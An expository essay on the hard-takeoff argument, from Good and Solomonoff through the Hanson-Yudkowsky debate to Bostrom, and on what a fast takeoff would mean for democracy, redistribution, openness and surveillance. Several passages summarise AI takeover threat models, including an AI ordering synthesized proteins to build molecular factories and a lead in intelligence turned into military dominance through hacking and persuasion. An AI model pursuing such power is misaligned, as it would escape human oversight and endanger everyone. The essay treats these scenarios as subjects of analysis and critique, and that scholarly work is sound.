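# Hard takeoff to artificial general intelligence and what it would mean for political commitments

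## The argument for a hard takeoff, 1965 to 2014

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence in months or less, too fast for institutions to respond in the usual way. AGI is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. In a gradual takeoff, the same transition takes years or decades, and people can see each step before the next one comes.

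The argument for a hard takeoff rests on a feedback loop. Designing AI is intellectual work, so an AI that does it well can help build a better AI, which can help build a still better one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If it makes AI progress accelerate dramatically, they call the result an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion might still take ten years, so it is not necessarily a hard takeoff. For decades people discussed these ideas mainly on internet forums and in popular books. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that leading AI companies now talk increasingly of having an AI system design and build its successor.

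The speed of such a change matters for politics, especially for liberal democracy, meaning elected government bound by law, with individual rights and divided power. James Madison, defending the American constitution in 1788, wanted each branch of government to have the means and the motive to resist the others. The same reasoning applies to every check on power, meaning the courts, legislatures, rivals, employees and citizens able to stop an actor who overreaches. These checks work only while nobody is strong enough to ignore them. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that democracy is valuable because it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed. Correcting mistakes this way takes time. Elections come every few years, and a major law or lawsuit can take as long. If a change begins and ends between two elections, voters can respond at the polls only after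 it is over.

### Fast, sudden, and in one place

Arguments for a hard takeoff often conflate three claims: that progress is fast, that it breaks from its earlier trend (a discontinuity), and that it happens inside one project while everyone else falls behind.

A takeoff can be very fast without being discontinuous or producing a single winner. If some measure of AI ability doubles every month, it grows about 4,000-fold in a year, but there is no discontinuity if it had been doubling every month all along. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which software copies of scanned human brains do the economy's work. The world economy then doubles within months, with no one part of it growing much faster than the rest.

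Speed does make the claim about one project more plausible, though. If ability doubles monthly, a rival one month behind has half the leader's ability, but if it doubles daily, the rival has about a billionth. Ord argues more generally that self-improvement widens the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. This assumes that the rival stays a month behind, but it might copy the leader, buy from it or steal from it. Much of the disagreement between 2008 and 2014 was about this possibility.

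### Good's argument

Alan Turing had already said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", a remark that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists among the forerunners. But the mechanism came from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good sketched it in 1959 and set it out in a paper that most writers date to 1965, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). The reasoning takes one paragraph:

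1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

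Step 3 follows from the two before it. If people built the first machine, one round of improvement also follows, because a better designer than its makers should be able to improve on what they made. The problem is step 4. Good called the explosion unquestionable, but the definition does not specify how large the second gain would be compared with the first, or the third compared with the second, or how long each would take. Good argued for an intelligence explosion of some kind but gave no argument that it would take months.

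Good was hopeful about this. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He expected these machines to make useful political and economic suggestions, which people would need because of the problems the machines had created.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010) put the reasoning into premises 45 years later, in *The Singularity*. He called the missing step the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, each machine builds a successor better than itself by at least the same margin, and enough rounds lead to superintelligence.

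Chalmers also showed how the thesis could fail. A 10 percent gain in one generation might yield a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent. If the gains kept halving, the improvements would never stop, but the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent. Chalmers thought the thesis was the most promising point for opponents to attack, and later expressed mild disappointment that none of the 27 authors who replied in a journal issue had concentrated on it.

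Two of Chalmers's qualifications matter for politics. First, his conclusion holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, as disasters, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention might. Second, an explosion in one ability brings an explosion in others only if they are closely correlated. A machine might become enormously better at programming, and so at programming its successors, without becoming enormously better at taking over the world. Chalmers calls the strength of that correlation a substantive question. He writes that the steps beyond human level would come "soon after", meaning within decades, though he thinks "within years" is not unreasonable.

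### Researchers who run on their own chips

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, was the first person to put dates on the process. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) observed that human researchers halve the cost of computing about every four years, and asked what would happen when the computers they build become researchers.

Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with $c = 1$ at the start. Let $x$ be the computing power a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. $R$ is yearly spending on artificial researchers, in units of what it would cost at the start to match the whole human community. Then

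$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R\,x, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = A\,c.$$

In words: spending adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper, while computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set $A$ at about 0.173, which reproduces the four-year doubling when only the human community is at work. A community twice the size halves the doubling time to two years. Combining the two equations gives

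$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R + \frac{A}{2}\,(c^2 - 1).$$

The square makes the growth explosive, so $c$ goes to infinity at a finite date for any positive amount of spending. That date is 4.62 years away with $R = 1$, 11.11 years away with $R = 0.1$, and 21.51 years away with $R = 0.01$, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, writing that such results usually mean the equations break down before that point, and he settled for a growth factor of at least 100 in the 11 years of the middle case. The arithmetic is sound, but its inputs are mostly assumptions. He assumed that each researcher, human or machine, contributes as much to the percentage improvement in chips as the last one did, however good the chips already are. He also assumed that better designs lead to cheaper computing with no delay for building factories.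 He admitted that he was relying on "a faith based on performance of the past" for the technologies needed to keep the trend going.

Solomonoff's timetable is also slower than its reputation suggests. He allowed about ten years to go from one machine of roughly human ability to ten thousand, and then the 11 years given by the equation. That is a gradual takeoff with a very steep end. Solomonoff worried about how quickly it would produce new technologies. He asked readers to imagine relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year. New technologies had usually come slowly enough for societies to adjust, and even so, he thought, people had handled nuclear energy badly. He hoped that intelligent machines would help by explaining each new technology and predicting the results of social action, but he was not certain that people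 would use the help wisely.

The version that most people know is simpler, and it comes from an essay that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Chalmers quotes it. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research. When AIs of human ability take over the research, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers now run on chips twice as fast, so they do their next two years of work in one calendar year, the two years after that in six months, then three months, and so on:

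$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

After four years there have been infinitely many doublings. On a mailing list that November, Hanson (1996) replied with two objections in two lines. Computer power does not equal smartness, and Yudkowsky needed an argument that each doubling takes the same two years of work. Both are good objections. The sum also depends on every part of the work speeding up. If each round includes a fixed six months of, say, building a chip factory, growth never gets faster than one doubling every six months. That would still be remarkable, but it is ordinary exponential growth with no date at which it runs to infinity. (Ord's name for the time one round takes, from one AI system to the improved system it helps build, is the generation time.)

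Yudkowsky soon abandoned most of this. He called the example an introduction to positive feedback, not a technical argument, and said it did not describe a plausible situation (Yudkowsky 1998). He wrote that nobody had justified assuming that the doubling would continue forever or that AIs would have the same abilities as people. He thought the real change would be more abrupt, because the example included gains in speed but not in intelligence.

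Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) made "singularity" the popular word for this idea. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, expected intelligence beyond the human level between 2005 and 2030, and denied that such a machine would be anybody's tool. His most useful remark was that the software would probably be tricky to write, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the human brain. If so, the first such program would have a good deal of spare computing power available, and could run faster or in many copies without anyone making a new chip. This is one of the few early reasons to expect the first steps beyond human level to be quick, and it depends on software coming last.

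### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

None of these writers had said much about who would own the machine. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated that question on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. Their exchange fills most of a long book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden local takeoff. Haggstrom (2013), summarising the dispute, describes the scenario as a spiral of self-improvement that might last weeks or even hours and end with an AI able to take over the world.

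Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep each round of improvements to itself until it can emerge and dominate most industries. An investor would need convincing that this plan had even a tiny chance. Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could improve the tools for improving computers. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had as good a head start on a self-improving technology as anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed.

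Hanson drew the general lesson that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a big community of builders and users. He argued that one competitor is more likely to pull far ahead when a design depends on a few crucial choices or when past wins make the next win easier, and less likely to when information leaks, standards are shared or firms need one another's products. In his view, farming and industry had produced far less lopsided wins than some earlier innovations, mainly because information leaked more easily. In an early safety argument for openness, he concluded that anyone who fears a single dominant competitor should want to promote the conditions that keep competitors close.

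Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. He cared most about how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. Engelbart's tools did not improve Engelbart's brain. Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion* uses Intel as an example. Giving its engineers computers from ten years in the future would not make chip progress ten times faster, because human brains still do the designing. That limit disappears once the designers themselves run on the chips. Yudkowsky's precedent was the human species. Our ancestors pulled away from the other apes instead of staying level with them through trade, because a useful mutation in one species does not spread to another.

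In a live debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, Hanson said that the key question was how local change would be at the start, not how fast it might eventually become. He argued that steady self-improvement would not be enough for one team to win; the team would need an insight that gave it a vast advantage over all the others in its ability to self-improve. He thought this unlikely, based on what economists know about innovation and on his own nine years in AI research, where "new" architectures kept turning out to be old ones under other names. His example was Eurisko, a self-modifying program by Douglas Lenat whose growth ran out. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge and began building a huge knowledge base called Cyc. Yudkowsky pointed out that Cyc had not taken off either, so adding facts was evidently not enough.

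Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how firms handle secrets. Hanson pointed to Silicon Valley, where companies accept that departing employees will take secrets with them because new employees bring in secrets from other companies. Yudkowsky replied that this is a side effect. He said that firms either publish their research or keep it to themselves, and that he knew of no group of leading firms that pooled its secrets and shut out the rest. Hanson allowed one exception to his own view, that a country in a total war would be wise to keep a technology of direct military use within its alliance.

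The evidence on the two sides is hard to compare. Hanson had many cases, but all of them involve human inventors, whose brains stay the same from one invention to the next. Yudkowsky had only one case in which the brains themselves improved, and that took millions of years. So the historical record favours Hanson while people do most of the research, but it is a much weaker guide to what happens afterwards.

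### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper is the most careful statement of his side. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In Yudkowsky's paper, the explosion depends on a quantity called returns on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further an AI improves by using its improved abilities to improve itself.

Yudkowsky illustrated the argument for a hard takeoff with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A reaction grows if $k$, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. In Chicago $k$ was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give $k = 1.0006$ on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth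 of a second. With the same $k$, it would have grown more than a thousand times faster because each round of fissions would have taken less time. The example shows that a claim about speed needs two numbers, the gain per round and the length of a round. It does not show that an AI's $k$ is above 1, and Yudkowsky said he intended no argument by analogy.

Yudkowsky then described three possible worlds. In the "fizzle", $k$ is below 1, so each further gain takes exponentially more effort and self-improvement gradually stops. In the "combustion", $k$ is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. AI raises growth step by step, no single system contributes more than a small fraction of the total, and people have some chance to react. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In the "explosion", $k$ is far above 1 and the rounds of self-improvement are short.

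A hard takeoff of this last kind requires an AI that can do much better computer science than its inventors. Most of the gains must come from better software, or from computing power the AI can rent or steal at short notice, rather than from new chip factories. (Later writers call an explosion driven by software alone, with the stock of chips fixed, a software intelligence explosion. They use "compute" to mean the computing power used to train AI, run it and test research ideas.) The AI must keep reinvesting its gains until it has a huge advantage over humans in solving problems, and it must be able to turn that advantage into power over the physical world, starting from existing technology.

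Yudkowsky's main evidence for the large returns was human evolution. Natural selection is crude and blind, and it stayed much the same over the relevant period. Yet there is no sign that it needed ten times as long for each successive improvement in our ancestors' brains. If constant outside pressure could produce steady gains, a mind that supplies the pressure itself, and supplies more of it as it improves, ought to improve at an accelerating rate. He added that humans show many signs of poor design. Most of us cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads, for example, and nothing suggests that human intelligence is a natural upper limit.

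This argument counts against the sceptical claim that gains in intelligence always require exponentially more resources, but it is weaker support for a takeoff in months. As Yudkowsky conceded, the most impressive data come from a single species, and the problems that are hard for evolution need not be the ones that are hard for engineers. Computer chess, the example he could measure best, gave mixed evidence. Exponentially more computing power produced only steady gains in playing strength, but the algorithms had recently improved much faster than the hardware.

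The last supposition had the least support. Yudkowsky sketched an AI that works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the results to build molecular factories. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program, went a long way towards solving protein structure prediction without a general takeoff. This suggests that the problem was a poor milestone for an AI's progress towards superintelligence, though it does not refute the scenario, which requires much more than prediction.

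The paper sets out two extremes, local and global, for whether a takeoff would involve one project or many. In the local one, there are few leading projects, they keep their research secret, and their systems differ too much to exchange improvements. One project finds the crucial step a week before the next, and explosive growth turns that week into an enormous lead. In the global one, there are many projects with similar systems, selling an innovation earns more than hoarding it, and laggards catch up easily, much as China has grown faster than Australia. Even then, Yudkowsky warned, "global" might not include people, because a new algorithm that any AI can install does not transfer to a human brain.

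Yudkowsky leaned towards the local extreme because he expected returns so large that they would outweigh most other considerations. If a trick yields superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it, no rival will find it in the same five seconds. His belief in a single winner therefore followed mostly from his belief in extreme speed, which he based on the argument from evolution. But chess programs had improved faster once their developers began to share code, and this had moved him towards taking Hanson's picture seriously. He also thought the difference might be narrow enough for policy to decide.

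Other parts of the scenario were simply assumed. Yudkowsky asked how fast an AI could improve if it was trying its hardest and nobody set out to impede it, so that people could discuss returns without expertise in international politics. This is a sensible way to isolate one quantity, but the answer is an upper limit on speed, and a forecast would have to include governments, rivals and nervous employees. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, likewise refer to a single AI "for simplicity". They add in a note that several might take off at about the same time and compete for years or decades, with even less predictable results.

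### Bostrom's synthesis

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these strands together for a wide readership. Its contribution, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academic thought. For the speed of a takeoff Bostrom offered a formula:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

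Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The formula is close to a definition, so it cannot be wrong, but it helps distinguish the possible cases. Suppose the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its own intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is linear. This last case is equivalent to the failure of Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

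Bostrom had a good argument that effort, the top of the fraction, would grow. A promising system would attract money and talent, and effort would grow again past what he called the crossover, the point where most of the improvement comes from the system's own work. He could only list reasons why recalcitrance, the bottom of the fraction, might be low. Spare hardware might already be available, as Vinge had suggested. A system that learned to read well could absorb the internet. A project might lack one essential piece for years and then find it. He concluded that a takeoff, if one came at all, would probably be explosive. He had no measurement of recalcitrance to support this, and other forecasters would soon make a detailed case for gradual change.

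He distinguished three speeds by how much each would leave for people to do:

| Takeoff | Duration | Room for a political response | Projects at the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Time to try policies, train experts and build new institutions | Probably several |
| Moderate | Months or years | Time to use existing institutions, little time to create new ones | One or several |
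| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost none; the outcome depends on earlier preparation | Probably one |

"Hard takeoff", in the sense of months or less, covers his fast case and the quicker part of his moderate one.

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one actor overpower all others. A "singleton" is a world order with a single highest decision-maker that nobody can challenge. That decision-maker could be a democratic world government, a dictator or an AI.

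Bostrom argued from a fast takeoff to a decisive strategic advantage by comparing the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between the leader and the runner-up in a technological race. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union. Either gap would let the leader finish a takeoff of a few weeks alone, but only a gap like the one for the bomb would be enough if the takeoff lasted two years. He considered that a rival might catch up by spying or copying, but how well a leader could keep its secrets during a takeoff was a matter of judgement, as it had been between Hanson and Yudkowsky. He used scenarios involving hacking, persuasion and new weapons to support the claim that a large lead in intelligence would then yield military and economic dominance. The scenarios show how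 this might happen, but how long the physical steps would take remained mostly an assumption.

The argument also assumes that the winner would use its advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not try to rule the world. Bostrom replied that people hold back for reasons that might not apply to an AI acting for itself. They fear losses more than they value further gains, they are unsure of their chances, and they depend on organisations whose members may refuse. The reply is less convincing for a company or government that owns the AI, because its leaders would still need the cooperation of staff, officers and officials, at least until the AI could do their work as well as they do.

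## What superintelligence was first said to change in politics, 2014 to 2020

Bostrom next asked what governments should do if superintelligence were coming. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) imagined cheap machines that can do almost all human work, including research, and that may quickly build better machines. Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn worked with Bostrom at Oxford on the governance of AI. The three wrote a first version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, in 2016 and published the final one in a 2020 book on the ethics of AI.

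They assumed that superintelligence would arrive this century and asked what would follow, without arguing that it was likely. A footnote mentions surveys in which most AI researchers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2050 or 2060, and superintelligence likely within another 30 years. A 30-year transition would be gradual, so the surveys don't particularly support a hard takeoff.

### How far should anyone move?

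Writers on political ideals usually defend an ideology or assume one. Bostrom and colleagues did neither. They asked how far the prospect of superintelligence should move people from wherever they already stand. In mathematics, a vector field is a map with an arrow at every point. On this map each point is a political position, and the arrow shows which way to move:

$$X \;\longrightarrow\; f_Y(X)$$

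$X$ is the weight someone gives to an aim today, such as economic equality, and $f_Y(X)$ is the weight they should give it under $Y$, the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. The method works only if the changes from $X$ to $f_Y(X)$ follow a pattern across ideologies. Otherwise, $f$ would just be a lookup table with a separate answer for each ideology.

The authors group their conclusions under four headings: efficiency, allocation (which includes economic equality), population and process. They only outline the function for economic equality, but give enough numbers elsewhere in the paper to work it through.

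For 5 percent of world output to give everyone $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare, output would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, assuming the 2018 population. That is about six doublings. World output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. Hanson estimates that an economy of brain emulations would double every year, or even every month, which would reduce the wait to about six years or six months.

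A libertarian might oppose nearly all redistribution because taxes take what people have earned and discourage them from working. If machines do the work, the second objection mostly disappears. The first remains, but another libertarian principle now supports redistribution. Whoever builds superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk of a catastrophe, including, for example, a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. Many libertarians agree that people who impose a risk on others without their consent owe them something. Nobody can compensate her after human extinction, so she would need a share of the benefits if things go well. The money need not come from taxes, since the ten richest Americans already give away about 10 percent on average.

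An egalitarian already supports a guaranteed income, so the 5 percent changes little. The problem is the rest of the economy, because superintelligence would shift income from wages to capital, and income from capital is less evenly spread. If one company kept the other 95 percent, everyone would have $40,000 and the world would still be more unequal than it has ever been. The egalitarian should therefore worry less about poverty and more about who owns the machines.

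As a crude numerical example, let $X$ be the share of output that a person wants to redistribute, and let $f(X)$ be the larger of $X$ and 5 percent. A libertarian at 1 percent moves to 5, while an egalitarian at 30 percent stays there. The scale does not capture the change in the egalitarian's thinking from incomes to ownership. The authors allow for this when they write that $f$ may have to redefine equality as well as reweight it.

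People who disagree about how much the rich should give can still agree on a minimum. "Public Policy and Superintelligent AI" calls this minimum "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny positive quantity. It argues that in a very rich world, whether the rich give anything matters more than whether they give 0.1 percent or 10 percent. But the minimum would be safe only while the AI's owners were willing to keep paying, because no tax collector could force an owner who was stronger than the state. As a partial answer, the paper suggests that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives, which is a reason to keep power widely spread.

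### Emergency powers, copied voters and fast government

The authors' efficiency goals include safety research, orderly change and what they call conditional stabilisation. Superintelligence might help someone invent a weapon that is cheap, easy to build and capable of destroying humanity. Conditional stabilisation means that someone should be able to step in if the world would otherwise fail to cooperate in time. That might require a singleton, worldwide surveillance or the suppression of dangerous knowledge. The authors therefore consider favouring development paths that give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, to use if the world needs stabilising.

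This conflicts with the paper's section on allocation, which lists a decisive strategic advantage as one way a single party could end up controlling everything. An actor strong enough to prevent a catastrophe could also intervene when no catastrophe threatens. The paper lists both considerations but doesn't say how to trade one off against the other.

Their best example under population concerns voting. One person, one vote has worked partly because nobody could create new adults at will. Suppose some digital minds deserve the vote as much as people do. A digital mind that could double its copies every day would have over a billion of them in 30 days, all probably voting alike. Democracies would then have to deny the vote to beings who deserve it, restrict the creation of new ones, or let political power go to whoever can afford the most copies. One remedy mentioned in the paper is to make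 votes heritable, so that anyone who creates a copy must split a vote with it.

On process, the authors say that governments may need to act with unusual speed and decisiveness. They write that it may be desirable to be able to change constitutions quickly, and to decide and impose global arrangements much faster than countries normally negotiate a treaty. They also mention, in brackets, the alternative of slowing AI down until slower institutions can cope.

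It is hard to be neutral between ideologies here. Constitutions are deliberately hard to change because the people who wrote them feared what a temporary majority or an ambitious leader might do. Someone who mainly fears abuse of power will therefore want slower AI, while someone more worried about paralysis will want faster government. Both can accept every assumption in the paper and still recommend policy changes in opposite directions.

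The paper also discusses what would become of consent if an AI could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. People might need their own AI adviser before a contract could bind them. Political participation could also be affected. It brings information into decisions and ensures that different interests count, but a superintelligence might do both without asking anyone. People would then have to decide whether taking part has value in itself. The paper leaves this question open and offers both cases only as illustrations. It concludes that societies may have to give up some norms, reinterpret others and guard still others more closely.

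A reader who posted *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* on the forum LessWrong could not tell how many of the important issues the list of desiderata covered, or why anyone should draw it up so early. The complaint is fair, because a government cannot use an unranked list of desirable qualities to decide what to do when two of them conflict. The method is more useful for a single commitment, because one can say which fact would change it.

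### Openness

In December 2015 Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory that meant to share its work with everyone. They told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs would be better than a few. Levy asked whether this would also help a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and that their many AIs would together contain the occasional bad actor. He said nothing could contain a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest. This is the old liberal argument for dividing power, and it resembles Hanson's 2008 argument for keeping competitors evenly matched.

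The blogger Scott Alexander replied the same month in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He argued that Dr. Evil was the wrong villain to worry about, and imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win an even race because he skips the testing. Alexander hoped that Dr. Good would have a lead, because the best researchers understand the danger and would work for him. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the AI on while Dr. Good is still testing.

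How much this matters depends on the speed of takeoff. If AI improves gradually, many AIs will be at about the same level, and people will have time to correct their faults. The main worry is then who controls them, and Alexander agreed that openness makes the most sense in that case. In a hard takeoff, wide ownership would not help, because an AI that nobody controls would follow too soon after the first useful one. Researchers who tested an AI about as clever as a cow would also learn little about how it would behave once it was far cleverer than they were.

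If the takeoff is fast but the AI stays obedient, Dr. Evil does become a serious threat, and publishing the research gives him the means. So openness fails in a hard takeoff whether or not people can control the AI, though for different reasons.

Alexander was not very worried about monopoly. He pointed out that people had once feared Microsoft, but competitors had overtaken it. He thought a government would probably act against any company that became a quarter as powerful as itself, unless a hard takeoff made the company's AI more powerful than the army before anyone noticed. He preferred constitutional limited government to Google taking over the world, but he considered losing it much less serious than human extinction.

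That ranking is hard to dispute, but the probabilities matter too. A policy that removes a 1 percent risk of extinction and adds a 50 percent risk of permanent dictatorship needs a better defence than that extinction is worse. Alexander also relied on governments to restrain companies. To reassure readers about a government that was itself the sole owner of superintelligence, he pointed out that the United States had mostly failed to exploit its nuclear monopoly.

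Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing, and that the public should fear large secret projects more than published code. If he is right, far fewer people could play the part of Dr. Amoral, but companies and governments could still afford the machines, and some may be careless.

OpenAI's leaders conceded more in private. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk the essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, replied in an email included in the court documents in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). He summarised the argument about a hard takeoff accurately and did not dispute it. In the same email, to which Musk answered "Yup", Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open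 as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that sharing all the science was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

Eight years later Musk sued. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported that his complaint described OpenAI as, in effect, a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft. OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's reply to show that Musk had never expected it to release AGI to everyone. The email supports that claim. But it gave no date or test for what counted as "closer", and the laboratory that would decide when to stop sharing also stood to profit from stopping, so outsiders could not tell whether it was acting out of caution or commercial interest.

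Safety researchers were also divided. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought many people had good reason to fear concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Bostrom supported openness about safety methods and goals, but thought openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the race. If a safety method takes six months and the leader is one month ahead, a leader who uses it loses the race. The close competition that Hanson favoured may therefore leave nobody time to be careful. In slides for a talk, Bostrom (2017) recommended "openness for now" and preparing for leading groups to pool their research and stop publishing later.

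### A vulnerable world

Privacy, limited policing and national sovereignty were the next commitments said to be affected. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and an invention cannot be undone. His example was nuclear weapons, which need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, both hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, secrecy would eventually have failed and a few people would have blown up cities.

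The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve its gravest problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few want mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident it is false. He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

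| Type | Imagined case | Why it ends badly | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | A tiny minority wants destruction, and anyone can cause it | Near-perfect preventive policing |
| 2a | A safe nuclear first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Global government strong enough to restrain them |
| 2b | Far worse global warming | Millions of people gain a little from acts that add up to disaster | Rules that bind every state |
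| 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | Everyone involved wrongly believes it is safe | More caution, if nobody less careful follows |

A race to superintelligence can be a type 2a vulnerability, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and letting a more reckless rival win. A hard takeoff could also compress decades of invention into a short time, so that many inventions arrive before people can examine any of them.

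Bostrom considers four remedies and finds two of them weak. He argues that stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, though slowing the most dangerous branches makes sense. Changing human motives would help little against type 1, where one determined person may be enough to cause disaster. The remaining two remedies are preventive policing and global governance.

To show what the policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send the police. At $140 per person a year, Bostrom calculates, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. (That holds if output is adjusted for local prices. At market exchange rates the figure is nearer 1.3 percent.)

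The consequences for sovereignty are equally drastic. If a single engineered germ could kill billions, one country without such a system would endanger all the others. A country that refused because its constitution protects privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists, even if it was otherwise well governed. The hypothesis also does not require the global authority to be democratic, so one superpower able to impose a solution on everyone else would be enough.

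Bostrom argues that the obvious liberal alternative, waiting until a particular danger appears, may leave too little time. Surveillance on this scale would take years to build and treaties can take decades, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. He therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby, but admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which someone might activate. Safeguards could reduce the risk, for example a rule that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can see a recording. He concludes only that the hypothesis gives *one* reason for more surveillance and global government, and that the strength of this reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is.

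Bostrom says almost nothing in the paper about the dangers of stronger government, on the grounds that they are well known. Hanson objected in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that anyone who looks for new advantages of government in an unfamiliar future should look equally hard for new disadvantages. Bostrom does list some serious ones. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone cautious and conventional, and a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. A forum post, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, rejects worldwide surveillance because it would make permanent totalitarianism more likely. Since Bostrom set the threshold for devastation well below extinction, these measures could do more harm than some of the disasters they prevent.

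Hanson also asked for evidence that small groups were becoming more destructive. Many people in technology believed this, but he had seen no data series that showed it. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had compared how deadly weapons are for their price and found assault rifles and nuclear bombs about equal. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. These findings should lower the probability that people give to Bostrom's hypothesis, and so weaken his argument, though they do not refute a hypothesis about inventions that nobody has made yet. Hanson also worried that extreme cases make bad law. Nobody has a reliable way to weigh a story about a homemade bomb, which favours more government, against a story about an everlasting tyranny, which favours less.

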